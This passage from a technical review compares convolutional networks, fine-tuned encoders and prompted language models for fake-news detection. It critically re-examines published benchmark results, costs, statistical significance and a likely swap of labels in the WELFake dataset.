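Pooling keeps only the size of a filter's response and discards the position of the phrase, the number of times it occurred and its distance from other phrases. Suppose the first paragraph of an article describes a secret plot and the tenth reports that police found the supporting documents to be forged. One filter responds to the plot and another to the forgery, and the output layer adds the two contributions. The sum does not show that the second passage refutes the first.

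The largest response may not be the most useful one. *Sequential Learning of Convolutional Features for Effective Text Classification* (2019) tested a network of Kim's type that kept the second-highest response, or the third, and so on, and found that performance varied arbitrarily with the choice. Another option is k-max pooling, which keeps several responses per filter in their original order. Kalchbrenner, Grefenstette and Blunsom (2014) built a deeper network around it in *A Convolutional Neural Network for Modelling Sentences*. In Kim's comparison on film reviews, this network and Kim's were practically level, scoring 48.5% and 48.0% with five classes, and 86.8% and 87.2% with two. These tests used single sentences, which have little long-range order to begin with, so they cannot show how much pooling loses on full articles.

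### Wang's networks on LIAR

Wang's 2017 experiment with LIAR was the first prominent use of Kim's design on fake news. Wang used word2vec vectors and 128 filters each of widths 2, 3 and 4 to sort PolitiFact statements into the six grades. A second, hybrid network also used the statement's subject and setting, and the speaker's name, job, home state, party and record of earlier false and half-true statements. It turned these fields into vectors, passed them through a small convolutional layer and an LSTM, and joined the result to the pooled text features.

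| Model | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Most common grade | 0.204 | 0.208 |
| Logistic regression, text | 0.257 | 0.247 |
| Support vector machine, text | 0.258 | 0.255 |
| LSTM in both directions, text | 0.223 | 0.233 |
| CNN, text | 0.260 | 0.270 |
| CNN, text and speaker's name | 0.277 | 0.248 |
| CNN, text and party | 0.259 | 0.248 |
| CNN, text and speaker's record | 0.246 | 0.241 |
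| CNN, text and all speaker information | 0.247 | 0.274 |

Wang's results hardly support the conclusion that speaker information brings a significant improvement. The test set has 1,283 statements, so the gain from 0.270 to 0.274 amounts to about five statements, and the sampling error is more than two percentage points either way. Adding any single field lowered the test score. On the validation set, which researchers normally use to choose a model, the network with all the speaker information did worse than the text-only CNN, and the one with only the speaker's name added did best.

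The CNN's lead over the support vector machine is also uncertain. Wang reports a paired test with p < 0.0001, but the lead is only about 19 statements. A paired test on correct answers could give so small a value only if exactly one of the models was right on about two dozen statements or fewer. That would be surprisingly few for two such different models at about 27% accuracy, so the test may have compared something else, such as the predicted grades.

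Wang did not test the networks on any other dataset. Later progress in predicting the six grades from text alone was modest. *Towards Knowledge-Grounded Natural Language Understanding and Generation* (2024) found only three other results for exactly this task, the best of which was 34.5%.

### TI-CNN, FNDNet and FakeBERT

Full articles gave far higher scores than LIAR's short statements. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2018), in *TI-CNN*, collected 11,941 fake articles from more than 240 websites and 8,074 real ones from the New York Times, the Washington Post and similar outlets. Their network has one branch for text and one for images. Each branch combines convolutional filters with hand-built features, such as counts of question marks and capital letters for the text, and the resolution and number of faces for the image. The whole network has 7.5 million parameters. On a held-out tenth of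 the data the F1 scores were:

| Model | F1 |
|---|---|
| Images only, CNN | 0.473 |
| Text, logistic regression | 0.478 |
| Text, CNN | 0.890 |
| Text, LSTM (first 400 words) | 0.892 |
| Text and images with hand-built features, TI-CNN | 0.921 |

The logistic regression score should not count as evidence for CNNs. Labelling every article fake would give an F1 of about 0.75 on this data, so a trained classifier's score of 0.478 suggests a faulty set-up. The input is a likelier cause than the one Yang and colleagues give, that a linear boundary cannot separate the data. They list the model with a text length of 1,000 words, like the neural networks, so it may have received a padded sequence of word IDs instead of word counts. The full network's three-point gain over the text-only CNN can't be credited to the images either, because the full network also uses hand-built text features.

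The articles are labelled by outlet, and the data contains at least one artificial clue to the label. Many of the fake articles had no title, so Yang and colleagues inserted the word "notitle", which became one of the most frequent words in fake titles. A single filter could learn to detect this word. They tested TI-CNN only on their own collection and named French election news as a next step.

Kaliyar, Goswami and colleagues (2020), in *FNDNet*, used a deeper network whose several hidden layers learn features from the text, and reported an accuracy of 98.36%. Researchers often cite this figure as the standard CNN result. It is an in-domain score on benchmark data, and without a well-built linear baseline it is weak evidence that the added depth helps, since Verma's logistic regression did about as well on ISOT.

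FakeBERT keeps the convolutional filters but replaces the embedding table with BERT, a pretrained encoder that computes each word's vector from the whole surrounding passage. Word2vec gives "plot" the same vector in a crime report and a film review, whereas BERT gives it different ones. A filter of width 3 over BERT vectors can therefore respond to information from well outside its window, which removes much of the disadvantage of short filters.

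*Quantifying correlations between information overload and fake news during COVID-19 pandemic* (2026), a study of Reddit posts, uses the same design. BERT vectors feed convolution and max-pooling layers, then fully connected layers that output "fake", "true" or "unverified". The researchers trained the new layers alone for ten passes through the data, then the whole network for five more. The classifier was better at finding fake items than at separating true from unverified ones. Its F1 scores come from cross-validation on labelled COVID-19 rumours, so they don't measure its performance on Reddit.

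### CNNs in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still propose CNNs, often with an LSTM after the filters to recover some word order. At a 2025 workshop, Karpinski, Borovyk and colleagues presented a network with frozen pretrained embeddings, 64 filters and an LSTM layer. An earlier version had scored 91.2% on its training data and 86.6% on unseen texts, so the team added dropout and widened the filters from five words to seven. Over six runs, the new version averaged 93.2% on 6,235 political articles, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. In the first run it scored 93.3%, compared with 91.4% for logistic regression.

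On a second dataset the network averaged 91.6%, and in the first run it scored only 0.18 points higher than logistic regression. Karpinski and colleagues call this dataset LIAR, but it has 5,912 items with two labels, so the score is not comparable with Wang's 27%. They describe the dataset both as training data and as a check on unseen news, so it is unclear whether the network was ever tested on a dataset it had not been trained on.

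*Advanced Health Misinformation Detection Through Hybrid CNN-LSTM Models* (2025) adds features from a theory of persuasion, such as sentiment and average sentence length, to a CNN followed by an LSTM. Its test data is COVID19-FNIR, where all but one of Sikosana's nine systems scored above 0.99, so it can hardly show that one design is better than another.

Sikosana's own comparison offers little support for the hybrids. On COVID19-FNIR the plain CNN scored 0.9948 and the CNN with an LSTM 0.9957, a gap smaller than the variation between random seeds. On the harder CONSTRAINT posts the plain CNN scored higher than both hybrids. Sikosana trained and tested separately on each dataset, and Siwek and colleagues used only ISOT. Dell'Oglio and colleagues include a CNN in their cross-dataset tests, but none of these recent studies gives a clear result for a CNN on a dataset it wasn't trained on.

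### The case for a CNN today

CNNs are small. Siwek's network has about 2.6 million parameters, which take up roughly 11 MB at four bytes each. CNNs are also fast, because their filters can process every position in a text at once, while an LSTM must process the text word by word. One of Siwek's explanation methods, which needs dozens of passes through the network, took 0.16 seconds per article for the CNN and 24 seconds for the LSTM. Sikosana ran the whole benchmark without a graphics processor.

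But linear classifiers are even smaller than CNNs, and on CONSTRAINT they were more accurate than every CNN. Pretrained encoders have also shrunk. *FakeZero* (2025) describes a version of DistilBERT compressed to 44 MB that classifies a post in 95 milliseconds in a laptop's web browser. *WISE* (2025) includes a TinyBERT with two layers and 128 numbers per word, the same width as Siwek's embeddings. Unlike a CNN trained from scratch, these models have already learned general patterns of the language before they are trained on fake news. A stand-alone CNN makes sense mainly where 44 MB is too much and word counts are not accurate enough, which is true of few applications.

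The case for convolution is stronger when it is one part of a larger detector. BERT's base model has about 110 million parameters and outputs 768 numbers per word. Applying 300 filters like Kim's to those vectors would add about 922,000 parameters, less than 1% of BERT's size. The paper on MCred, a detector that pairs BERT with a CNN, cites earlier work in which such a combination beat five other models on Arabic, Greek and Turkish tweets. MDFEND, a detector for news on several subjects, uses CNNs as its "experts".

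Convolutional filters may not be the best addition to an encoder. Roumeliotis and colleagues summarise a 2023 study by Alghamdi and others that added convolutional and recurrent layers to a BERT model pretrained on COVID-19 tweets. A recurrent layer gave the best result, an F1 of 98%.

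## Fine-tuned and prompted language models

BERT and the large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots both depend on self-attention, a mechanism that relates any word in a text to any other. Developers first train these models on huge amounts of ordinary text, without any examples labelled as fake. To detect fake news, a team can then train an encoder such as BERT further as a classifier, train a text generator further to output "fake" or "real", or ask a generator for a verdict without further training.

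### Self-attention

The network first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a vector that combines its embedding with its position. It then multiplies each vector by three learned matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v. The new vector for token i is

z_i = Σ_j a_ij v_j, with a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_m exp(s_im) and s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d

where d is the length of the key vectors. The score s_ij measures how well token j's key matches token i's query, and the exponential formula (softmax) turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

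The phrase "no evidence of a secret plot" was too long for the filters in the previous section. Here are invented scores for its last word, "plot":

| | no | evidence | of | a | secret | plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Weight | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The largest share of the new vector for "plot", 42%, comes from "no", so the next layer can treat this plot differently from one that an article asserts. A convolutional filter also ties its weights to fixed positions in its window, whereas attention computes new weights for every text from its words. Attention takes more computation, since a text of 500 tokens needs 250,000 scores each time the network applies it, while a filter of width 5 processes only 496 positions.

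BERT's base version has 12 layers and was trained on 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of Wikipedia, according to *Harnessing Large Language Models and Deep Neural Networks for Fake News Detection* (Papageorgiou, Varlamis and Chronis, 2025). During this training, BERT filled in hidden words using the text on both sides of each gap. Generators such as GPT and Llama can write text because they learn to predict the next token, with each token attending only to itself and earlier ones.

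BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, so the later parts of a long article may be cut off. For example, an article's tenth paragraph might report that the documents mentioned in its first were forged. If the tenth paragraph is cut off, attention can't connect it to the first.

### Training an encoder to classify

Fine-tuning an encoder takes five steps.

1. A tokeniser splits the article into tokens, puts a special marker at the start and cuts off anything beyond the length limit.
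2. The encoder turns the tokens into vectors. The final vector at the marker, h, represents the whole text.
3. A new output layer, the classification head, computes p(fake) = σ(w · h + b), where σ is the sigmoid function. It adds only 769 parameters to BERT's base version, one weight for each of the 768 numbers in h and a bias.
4. Training compares p with the label and adjusts the head and all the pretrained layers together. The steps are tiny, so that a few thousand articles do not wipe out what the encoder learned from billions of words.
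5. After each pass through the data, the team scores the model on a validation set, and at the end it keeps the best version.

Raza, Paulen-Patterson and Ding (2024), in *Fake News Detection*, fine-tuned with learning rates between 0.00001 and 0.00005 for up to 20 passes through the training data, stopping early when results no longer improved. Keeping the encoder fixed takes less computation. Papageorgiou and colleagues run each article through BERT once and train a separate neural network on the resulting vectors.

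### Training a generator to answer

A generative model has no classification head, so it is trained on pairs of prompts and answers. Raza and colleagues' prompt contains an instruction to classify news as real or fake, two solved examples (a study linking chocolate to happiness, labelled real, and aliens landing in Times Square, labelled fake) and the article to classify. The answer is one word, and training raises the probability that the model continues the prompt with the correct one.

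Fine-tuning all seven billion parameters of an open generative model such as Llama 2 or Mistral takes a lot of memory. Raza and colleagues used QLoRA with a rank of 64. QLoRA freezes each large weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose scaled product it adds to W. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has 16.8 million weights, A and B together have about 524,000 at this rank, or 3% as many. QLoRA also stores the frozen weights in 4 bits instead of the usual 16, which shrinks seven billion of them from 14 GB to about 3.5 GB.

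Because a generative model's output can vary from run to run, Raza and colleagues queried the fine-tuned model five times for each article and took the majority answer. Another option is to compare the probabilities the model assigns to "fake" and "real" as its next token, which gives a single score that can be used to classify each article with a threshold.

### Asking without training

Prompting does not change the model's parameters. A zero-shot prompt contains only the instruction and the article. A few-shot prompt adds some labelled articles, which influence the answer through attention. With a step-by-step (chain-of-thought) prompt, the model writes out its reasoning before giving the verdict. This can help because the tokens of the verdict can then attend to the reasoning. The steps in one such prompt, from *Leveraging LLMs for Identifying types of Misinformation on Reddit* by Ramesh,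 Gursale and colleagues, are to identify the purpose of the text, check facts and sources, and look for exaggeration or irony, signs of manipulation, and outright invention.

Word-count classifiers and convolutional filters trained from scratch learn only from the training articles. A large language model has also learned facts about the world and what usually happens, and can draw some conclusions from them. In the fake Nintendo example from the earlier section, a model that has stored the Switch's launch price of $299 can infer that a report of a $99 launch price is false. A fine-tuned encoder has far less of this knowledge, and training it on labels does little to make it use what it has.

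However, the facts LLMs have stored are not a dependable source. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) gave LLMs from four companies PolitiFact claims with their speakers and asked for one of the site's six grades for each. Without outside evidence, standard models had a macro-F1 of roughly 0.1 to 0.3, compared with about 0.17 for random guessing. The models could also answer "not enough information", which probably lowered the scores. Models that reason at length before answering scored only 0.06 higher on average. With summaries of PolitiFact's articles in the prompt, the best model reached 0.90, so the models could apply the grading scale once they had the facts.

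### GPT-3.5 against a fine-tuned BERT

*Bad Actor, Good Advisor* (Hu, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early test of prompting. It compared GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, with BERT on Weibo21, a dataset of Chinese social media posts, and GossipCop, which is in English. The researchers removed duplicates and tested on later items than they trained on, so near-copies of the training data could not inflate BERT's results. BERT was trained on 5,204 Chinese and 3,884 English items, using at most 170 tokens of each. GPT-3.5 received at most four labelled examples, two real and two fake.

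The table gives macro-F1. The last three rows are combinations of BERT with GPT-3.5's written reasoning.

| Method | Weibo21 | GossipCop |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, zero-shot | 0.676 | 0.568 |
| GPT-3.5, zero-shot, step by step | 0.677 | 0.666 |
| GPT-3.5, few-shot | 0.725 | 0.697 |
| GPT-3.5, few-shot, step by step | 0.681 | 0.702 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 0.753 | 0.765 |
| BERT plus rationales, simply joined | 0.767 | 0.777 |
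| ARG-D (no GPT-3.5 needed after training) | 0.771 | 0.778 |
| ARG | 0.784 | 0.790 |

With its best prompt, GPT-3.5 scored about three points below BERT in Chinese and six in English. Its accuracy on GossipCop was at most 81.3%, slightly below the 81.4% that a program would get by labelling every article real, since 1,024 of the 1,258 test articles were real.

GPT-3.5's explanations were more useful than its verdicts. Hu and colleagues sorted 500 explanations from each dataset by type of argument. Most were based on wording (65% in Chinese, 71% in English) or common sense (71% and 60%). For example, GPT-3.5 correctly rejected a story about an official with nine properties and six wives as wildly improbable. Only 17% of the Chinese explanations and 24% of the English ones relied on specific facts, and verdicts in that group were the least accurate, with a macro-F1 of about 0.63. In one case,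 GPT-3.5 accepted a false report that China had lowered the marriage age to 18, wrongly stating that this was already the law.

Hu and colleagues conclude that the model produces good arguments but cannot choose between them. Their evidence is an "oracle" that combines BERT with two GPT-3.5 prompts and counts an article as correctly classified if any of the three got it right. The oracle scored 0.908 and 0.878, which is weak support because three coin tosses would include at least one correct answer 87.5% of the time. A majority vote of the three, which could be used in practice, did worse than BERT alone.

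### ARG: rationales as input for a small model

The same paper proposes the adaptive rationale guidance network (ARG), in which a small model learns when to rely on the large one. GPT-3.5 writes two rationales for each article, one about its wording and one about common sense. One BERT model encodes the article and another encodes the rationales. Cross-attention then links the article and the rationales, taking queries from one and keys and values from the other.

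Two side tasks teach the network to use the rationales. In the first it predicts from a rationale which verdict GPT-3.5 reached, and in the second it predicts whether that verdict was correct. The network also learns how much weight to give each rationale, adds the weighted results to the article's own vector and classifies the sum. Training minimises

L = L_news + β₁ (U_wording + U_sense) + β₂ (V_wording + V_sense)

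where L_news is the error on the real-or-fake label, each U is the error in judging whether a rationale was useful, each V is the error in predicting GPT-3.5's verdict, and β₁ and β₂ set the balance.

ARG beat plain BERT by 3.1 points of macro-F1 in Chinese and 2.5 in English. Simply joining the rationale vectors to the article vector gave nearly half of that gain. On GossipCop, accuracy rose from 86.2% to 87.8%, or about 20 more articles classified correctly. GPT-3.5 had been right on about four-fifths of the articles that ARG got right and BERT got wrong, which suggests that the improvement came from the large model.

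ARG needs a call to GPT-3.5 for every article. ARG-D avoids this because it is trained to reproduce ARG's combined vector from the article alone. Hu and colleagues simulated a mixed system on one dataset, in which ARG-D classified most articles and ARG classified the 23% for which ARG-D's confidence was lowest. The mixed system's macro-F1 was 0.784, the same as when ARG classified every article.

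Later designs build on this division of labour. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lifelong Evolution* that the large model's knowledge goes out of date because ARG leaves it frozen, so they add a small trainable block to it for each new news event. *FACTGUARD* (He, Zhang and colleagues) uses common-sense guidance because fake news writers increasingly copy the style of real news.

### Encoders against fine-tuned generators

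Raza and colleagues fine-tuned open LLMs to detect fake news, although Hu and colleagues considered task-specific fine-tuning of an LLM almost impossible because of its size. Raza and colleagues collected 10,000 political articles from May to October 2023, and GPT-4 Turbo labelled each one as real or fake from its title and text. Four experts and four students then checked the labels, with agreement of about 72%. For comparison, the team used 10,000 articles from NELA-GT-2022 with publisher-level labels. The table gives F1 in per cent.

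| Model | GPT-4 labels, checked by people | Publisher-level labels |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 89.7 | 83.6 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 85.2 | 78.8 |
| DistilBERT, fine-tuned | 84.1 | 76.8 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 80.2 | 73.7 |
| Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned | 77.4 | 70.8 |
| Mistral 7B, five examples | 66.1 | 58.8 |
| Llama 2 7B, five examples | 55.7 | 50.7 |
| Mistral 7B, zero-shot | 55.0 | 46.7 |
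| Llama 2 7B, zero-shot | 47.8 | 48.2 |

The ranking is the same in both columns, except for the two zero-shot models at the bottom. Part of RoBERTa's lead may come from tuning, because Raza and colleagues tried nine combinations of batch size and learning rate for the encoders but did not run the same search for the generators. RoBERTa's F1 was 89.5% at the best setting and between 81.3% and 84.3% at the other eight, where it would lead Mistral by only one to four points.

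Raza and colleagues take the higher scores in the first column as evidence that the GPT-4 labels are more accurate than publisher-level ones, but the scores cannot show this. GPT-4 judged each article from its text, so its labels follow cues in the text that another language model can learn, whether or not those cues relate to truth. Publisher-level labels reflect the outlet's reputation, which is harder to infer from a single article.

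The study's other main finding, that LLMs are more robust to rewording, depends on a single example. The researchers wrote 15 versions of the headline "CDC confirms new treatment effective against flu" and counted "real" as the correct answer for all of them. They report 14 correct answers for the LLMs and 10 for the encoders. But two of the versions reverse the meaning, saying that the treatment is not effective or that the CDC denies it works. The LLMs called both real. The encoders called both fake, which is correct if the original headline is true. Re-marking those two answers and counting from the table's rows gives 13 correct answers for each LLM and 11 or 12 for the encoders. A model that always answered "real" would also get 13, so the test is not evidence of robustness.

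### How prompted models go wrong

Early chatbots could be poor at recognising true news. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalyses an experiment in which ChatGPT 3.5 judged 40 political headlines, half of them true. It identified 90% of the false headlines but only 3 of the 20 true ones, calling 4 false and answering "unsure" for 13. With "unsure" counted as an error, its accuracy was 52%.

A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model made the opposite error, flagging less than 6% of AI-written fakes whatever the writing strategy, according to *Many Ways to Be Fake* (2026).

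Some of the models' answers are unusable. Hu and colleagues sometimes gave GPT-3.5 a role to play, partly to reduce refusals. In the PolitiFact test by DeVerna and colleagues, 1,035 answers broke the required format, 675 of them from the smallest model, a Llama with 3 billion parameters. A second model recovered the intended labels. Format errors are therefore mostly a nuisance, but when a model refuses or answers "unsure", the operator must decide what to do with the article.

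Prompt wording can matter more than the choice of model. Ramesh and colleagues asked three small open LLMs to sort Reddit posts into true, satirical, misleading and "imposter" (bot-written) content. The table shows the models' accuracy; random guessing would score about 25%.

| Prompt | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Step by step | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.23 |
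| Few-shot | 0.53 | not reported | 0.38 |

Step-by-step reasoning was the best prompt for Gemma and the worst for Mistral. The order of the four categories in the prompt also changed accuracy. Ramesh and colleagues tried all 24 orders and found Mistral the least affected. They also fine-tuned RoBERTa on 1,000 posts and reached only 30% accuracy, barely better than guessing, so prompting can be more accurate when labels are scarce, though a score that low may also mean that the training went wrong.

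### Frontier models in 2026

*Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (Lai, 2026) tested four newer models on article text alone: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. The models had no web access. Each received a neutral prompt without examples and returned a verdict, a credibility score between 0 and 1 and a one-sentence reason. The articles, 1,421 entertainment stories and 379 hard-news stories from GossipCop, were all real, so every "fake" verdict was a false alarm.

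GPT-5.2 flagged 20.9% of the entertainment stories and 12.1% of the hard news as fake. DeepSeek-V3.2 flagged 17.5% and 7.4%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash flagged very few of either. Some of the false alarms may be errors in the labels, since GossipCop labels every E! Online article as real based on the outlet's reputation, but such errors would affect all four models alike.

A detector with a low false-alarm rate can still miss many fake articles. Lai also measured recall for DeepSeek, which detected 51.3% of 347 fake entertainment articles. With this recall and its false-alarm rate, DeepSeek would have a macro-F1 of about 0.65 on the mix of real and fake articles in Hu and colleagues' GossipCop test. That is close to GPT-3.5's 0.666 with a step-by-step prompt and well below BERT's 0.765. The samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that two years of progress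 had closed the gap with BERT for this model on celebrity gossip.

The models often based their explanations on the genre rather than the story. Lai coded 85 of the false alarms from DeepSeek and GPT-5.2. In 34%, the model treated a claim about someone's private life as impossible to verify, in 25% it cited entertainment journalism itself as a reason for doubt, and 7% showed both patterns. Rewriting 50 of the entertainment stories in a hard-news style did not help. DeepSeek flagged 10% as fake both before and after, while GPT-5.2's share rose from 22% to 32%.

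Lai also tried telling the models to act as fact-checkers of entertainment news. Before testing this on DeepSeek, Lai repeated the original prompt on the 249 false alarms, the real articles that DeepSeek had labelled fake. This time it labelled 94 of them (37.8%) real, even though the temperature was 0, a setting meant to make output repeatable. The overall rate of changed verdicts must be lower, because DeepSeek had already misjudged these articles once and many were probably borderline. The fact-checker prompt then corrected 77 of the remaining 155, though some of those might also have changed on another run, and recall did not fall. In a smaller trial with GPT-5.2, the prompt corrected 3 of 33 false alarms and created 7 new ones.

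Newer models catch many more AI-written fakes than GPT-4o does. GPT-4o flagged 2% to 29% of those in *Many Ways to Be Fake*, depending on how they were made, while GPT-5.1 flagged 47% to 88% and Gemini 3 Flash 55% to 95%. The single-dataset comparisons below include a fine-tuned GPT-4o, and Dell'Oglio and colleagues' ten-dataset test includes open LLMs.

### What it costs to run them

Small encoders are far cheaper per article. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) estimates the cost of a million requests for a general classification task, labelling film reviews and single sentences as positive or negative.

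| Model | Film reviews | Single sentences |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, fine-tuned | $12 | $5 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | $25 | $8 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | $33 | $7 |
| GPT-4o, zero-shot | $843 | $192 |
| GPT-4o, few-shot | $1,538 | $387 |
| Claude 4.5, zero-shot | $1,175 | $327 |
| Claude 4.5, few-shot | $2,120 | $600 |

On film reviews, which are closer in length to news articles, GPT-4o costs 33 times as much as BERT when the prompt has no examples. Adding examples nearly doubles the cost because the model processes them again with every request. Multi-step systems cost more. The system in *A Graph-Enhanced Defense Framework for Explainable Fake News Detection with LLM* (2026) breaks a claim into parts, generates competing explanations and then writes a final one. With GPT-3.5, this costs about $0.004 per claim, or $4,000 per million.

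Speed depends more on the set-up. For film reviews, the median response time was 0.48 seconds with BERT, 0.34 with GPT-4o and 1.31 with Claude 4.5. By contrast, in *Best of Both Worlds* (Mathur, Popuri and colleagues, 2026), classifying 10,000 survey responses took 12 minutes with RoBERTa and six hours with GPT-3.5. Putting several survey responses in one prompt cut the cost of GPT-3.5 by 70%. The paper's best system combined the two models and cost 4.4% as much as GPT-3.5 alone.

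These prices exclude the cost of labelling. An encoder must be trained on thousands of checked articles, and eight reviewers spent four weeks checking the 10,000 in Raza and colleagues' dataset. Running GPT-4o over 10,000 articles would cost about $8 at the film-review rate. For a newsroom with a few hundred suspicious articles a week, the saving from running an encoder is therefore too small to matter, and it should choose the more accurate model. A platform that screens millions of posts a day would save thousands of dollars daily with an encoder, or could use one to select the few posts worth sending to a large model.

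## Comparisons on a single dataset

The most direct way to compare the three families is to put one model of each kind through the same in-domain test. Roumeliotis and colleagues did roughly this in January 2025 with a CNN, BERT and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o classified 98.6% of the test articles correctly and the CNN only 58.6%. This gap overstates the advantage of large language models, because the CNN's low score is largely due to unsuitable training settings. GPT-4o's 12.3% accuracy without fine-tuning is probably the result of a labelling mistake.

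### Four models on 5,000 short articles

The articles came from WELFake. Because BERT reads at most 512 tokens, the team discarded every article longer than 2,560 characters so that all the models would see the same text. This left 14,881 articles, about a fifth of the dataset. The team drew 2,500 fake and 2,500 real articles from these, and used 3,200 for training, 800 for validation and 1,000 for testing. With long articles excluded, GPT-4o could not benefit from its capacity for very long texts, and the scores apply only to short news items.

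The team trained all four models for three passes through the data, in batches of six articles, with a learning rate of 0.00002. It also tested the two GPT models zero-shot.

| Model | Test accuracy | Training time | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 98.6% | 56 minutes | $54.30 |
| GPT-4o mini, fine-tuned | 98.6% | 30 minutes | $6.52 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 97.5% | 15 minutes | $2.54 |
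| CNN | 58.6% | 48 seconds | $0.14 |
| GPT-4o mini, zero-shot | 24.3% | none | none |
| GPT-4o, zero-shot | 12.3% | none | none |

OpenAI charged for 2.17 million training tokens to fine-tune each model, at about $25 per million for GPT-4o and $3 per million for GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o cost about eight times as much but was no more accurate. The team had expected a difference and repeated the fine-tuning several times, with the same result.

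### Eleven errors in a thousand

On this test of 1,000 articles, GPT-4o made 14 errors (98.6% accuracy) and BERT made 25 (97.5%). With so few errors, a different thousand articles could easily have given different counts. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true accuracies that fit the result, is 97.7% to 99.2% for GPT-4o, which overlaps with BERT's interval of 96.3% to 98.3%.

Overlap does not prove that the models are equally good, because both judged the same articles. McNemar's test is more sensitive: it counts only the articles that one model got wrong and the other got right, and checks whether one model made most of those errors. The published scores do not show how many errors the two models shared. The difference would pass the usual 5% threshold if BERT also made at least seven of GPT-4o's 14 errors, but not if they shared fewer.

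A larger test set would have made a gap of this size easier to detect. With separate samples for each model, an 80% chance of detecting it requires about 2,500 test articles, and the length filter had left 9,881 eligible articles unused.

Roumeliotis and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o beat BERT because training a model to predict the next word better captures how sentences flow, but 11 articles are weak evidence for this explanation. They also tried only one combination of settings for BERT, although tuning made a large difference to Raza and colleagues' RoBERTa.

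### Why the CNN scored 58.6%

A learning rate of 0.00002 suits BERT because fine-tuning makes small adjustments to it. The CNN used the same rate, although it started from random weights and random word vectors.

The training settings limit how far it could get. With 3,200 articles in batches of six, one pass takes 534 steps and three passes take about 1,600. The team used the Adam optimiser, which scales each step so that a weight usually moves by no more than about the learning rate. In 1,600 steps a weight can therefore travel roughly

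1,600 × 0.00002 = 0.032

and that is only if every step goes in the same direction. The usual default for Adam in Keras, the software library the team used for the CNN, is 0.001, or fifty times higher.

The recorded losses fit this explanation. A program that gives every article a 50% chance of being fake has a loss of 0.693. The CNN finished with a training loss of 0.625 and a validation loss of 0.588, whereas BERT's were 0.029 and 0.039. Keras averages the training loss over a whole pass through the data but measures the validation loss at the end of the pass, so the CNN's lower validation loss suggests it was still improving when training stopped. The published precision and F1 also imply that the CNN gave the same label to about 800 of the 1,000 test articles. It correctly labelled 88% of one class and 29% of the other.

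Roumeliotis and colleagues blame both the small number of labels and the design of CNNs, which they argue is poorly suited to language. More labels would probably have helped, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of too few labels from the effect of too little training. At the recorded price, training for thirty passes instead of three would have cost about $1.40.

Training settings can change a network's score by a similar amount even when the data is plentiful. *MCred*, which presents a detector that pairs BERT with a CNN, reports results for the same network trained on WELFake with four optimisers. At a dropout rate of 0.5, accuracy was 99.0% with Adam, 82.6% with plain gradient descent, 75.9% with Adagrad and 50.7% with RMSProp. Lowering the dropout rate to 0.3 raised the RMSProp score to 94.8%.

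### Far below chance

Zero-shot GPT-4o classified 123 of the 1,000 test articles correctly. Random guessing would get about 500 right, with a standard deviation of about 16. Ignorance cannot explain a score that far below chance, because the model has to recognise most of the fakes to mislabel them so consistently. The most likely explanation is that the labels "fake" and "real" were swapped somewhere between the dataset and the scoring.

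Roumeliotis and colleagues contradict themselves on which WELFake label means fake. They first describe 35,028 articles as "real (0)" and 37,106 as "fake (1)", but a few lines later they list 0 as fake and 1 as real, and they use the second convention in their prompt. The public record, *WELFake dataset for fake news detection in text data*, also uses 0 for fake. But the MCred team, which includes three of the four people who created WELFake, uses 1 for unreliable news and 0 for reliable news.

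The number of articles with each label can help decide between the two. In *When Benchmarks Mislead*, Haroon (2026) removed empty and duplicate entries from WELFake, leaving 34,791 articles labelled 0 and 28,330 labelled 1. Comparing these counts with the published totals shows how many articles of each kind the cleaning must have removed.

| | If 0 means fake | If 0 means real |
|---|---|---|
| Real articles removed | 6,698 of 35,028 (19%) | 237 of 35,028 (0.7%) |
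| Fake articles removed | 2,315 of 37,106 (6%) | 8,776 of 37,106 (24%) |

The right-hand column fits much better, because WELFake appears to contain the whole of ISOT. Subtracting MCred's counts of the Kaggle and McIntire articles leaves 21,508 real and 23,573 fake articles for the Reuters and BuzzFeed parts together. ISOT has almost the same numbers, 21,417 and 23,481. Verma found 225 duplicate texts among ISOT's real articles and 6,026 among its fake ones. If 0 meant fake, about 6,500 of the roughly 13,600 real articles from outside ISOT would have to be duplicates or empty, while most of ISOT's duplicate fakes would have to have survived the cleaning. It is much more likely that 1 means fake in the file and that the public record has the labels reversed.

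In that case, GPT-4o was marked wrong nearly every time it followed the prompt and judged an article correctly. Reversing the labels raises its accuracy from 12.3% to 87.7% and the mini model's from 24.3% to 75.7%. No source directly confirms the reversal, so these corrected figures are an inference, though a strong one.

The prompt is a second possible cause. It specified a field named "fake", with 0 for fake and 1 for not fake, and a model could easily put 1 there to mean "yes, fake". This would also reverse the answers, but only if 0 meant fake in the file. If the file's labels were reversed too, the two mistakes would cancel out and the score would look normal. One mistake must therefore have dominated, and the correction is the same either way. The mini model may have used 1 to mean fake in some answers and not fake in others, in which case 75.7% understates how well it classified the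 articles.

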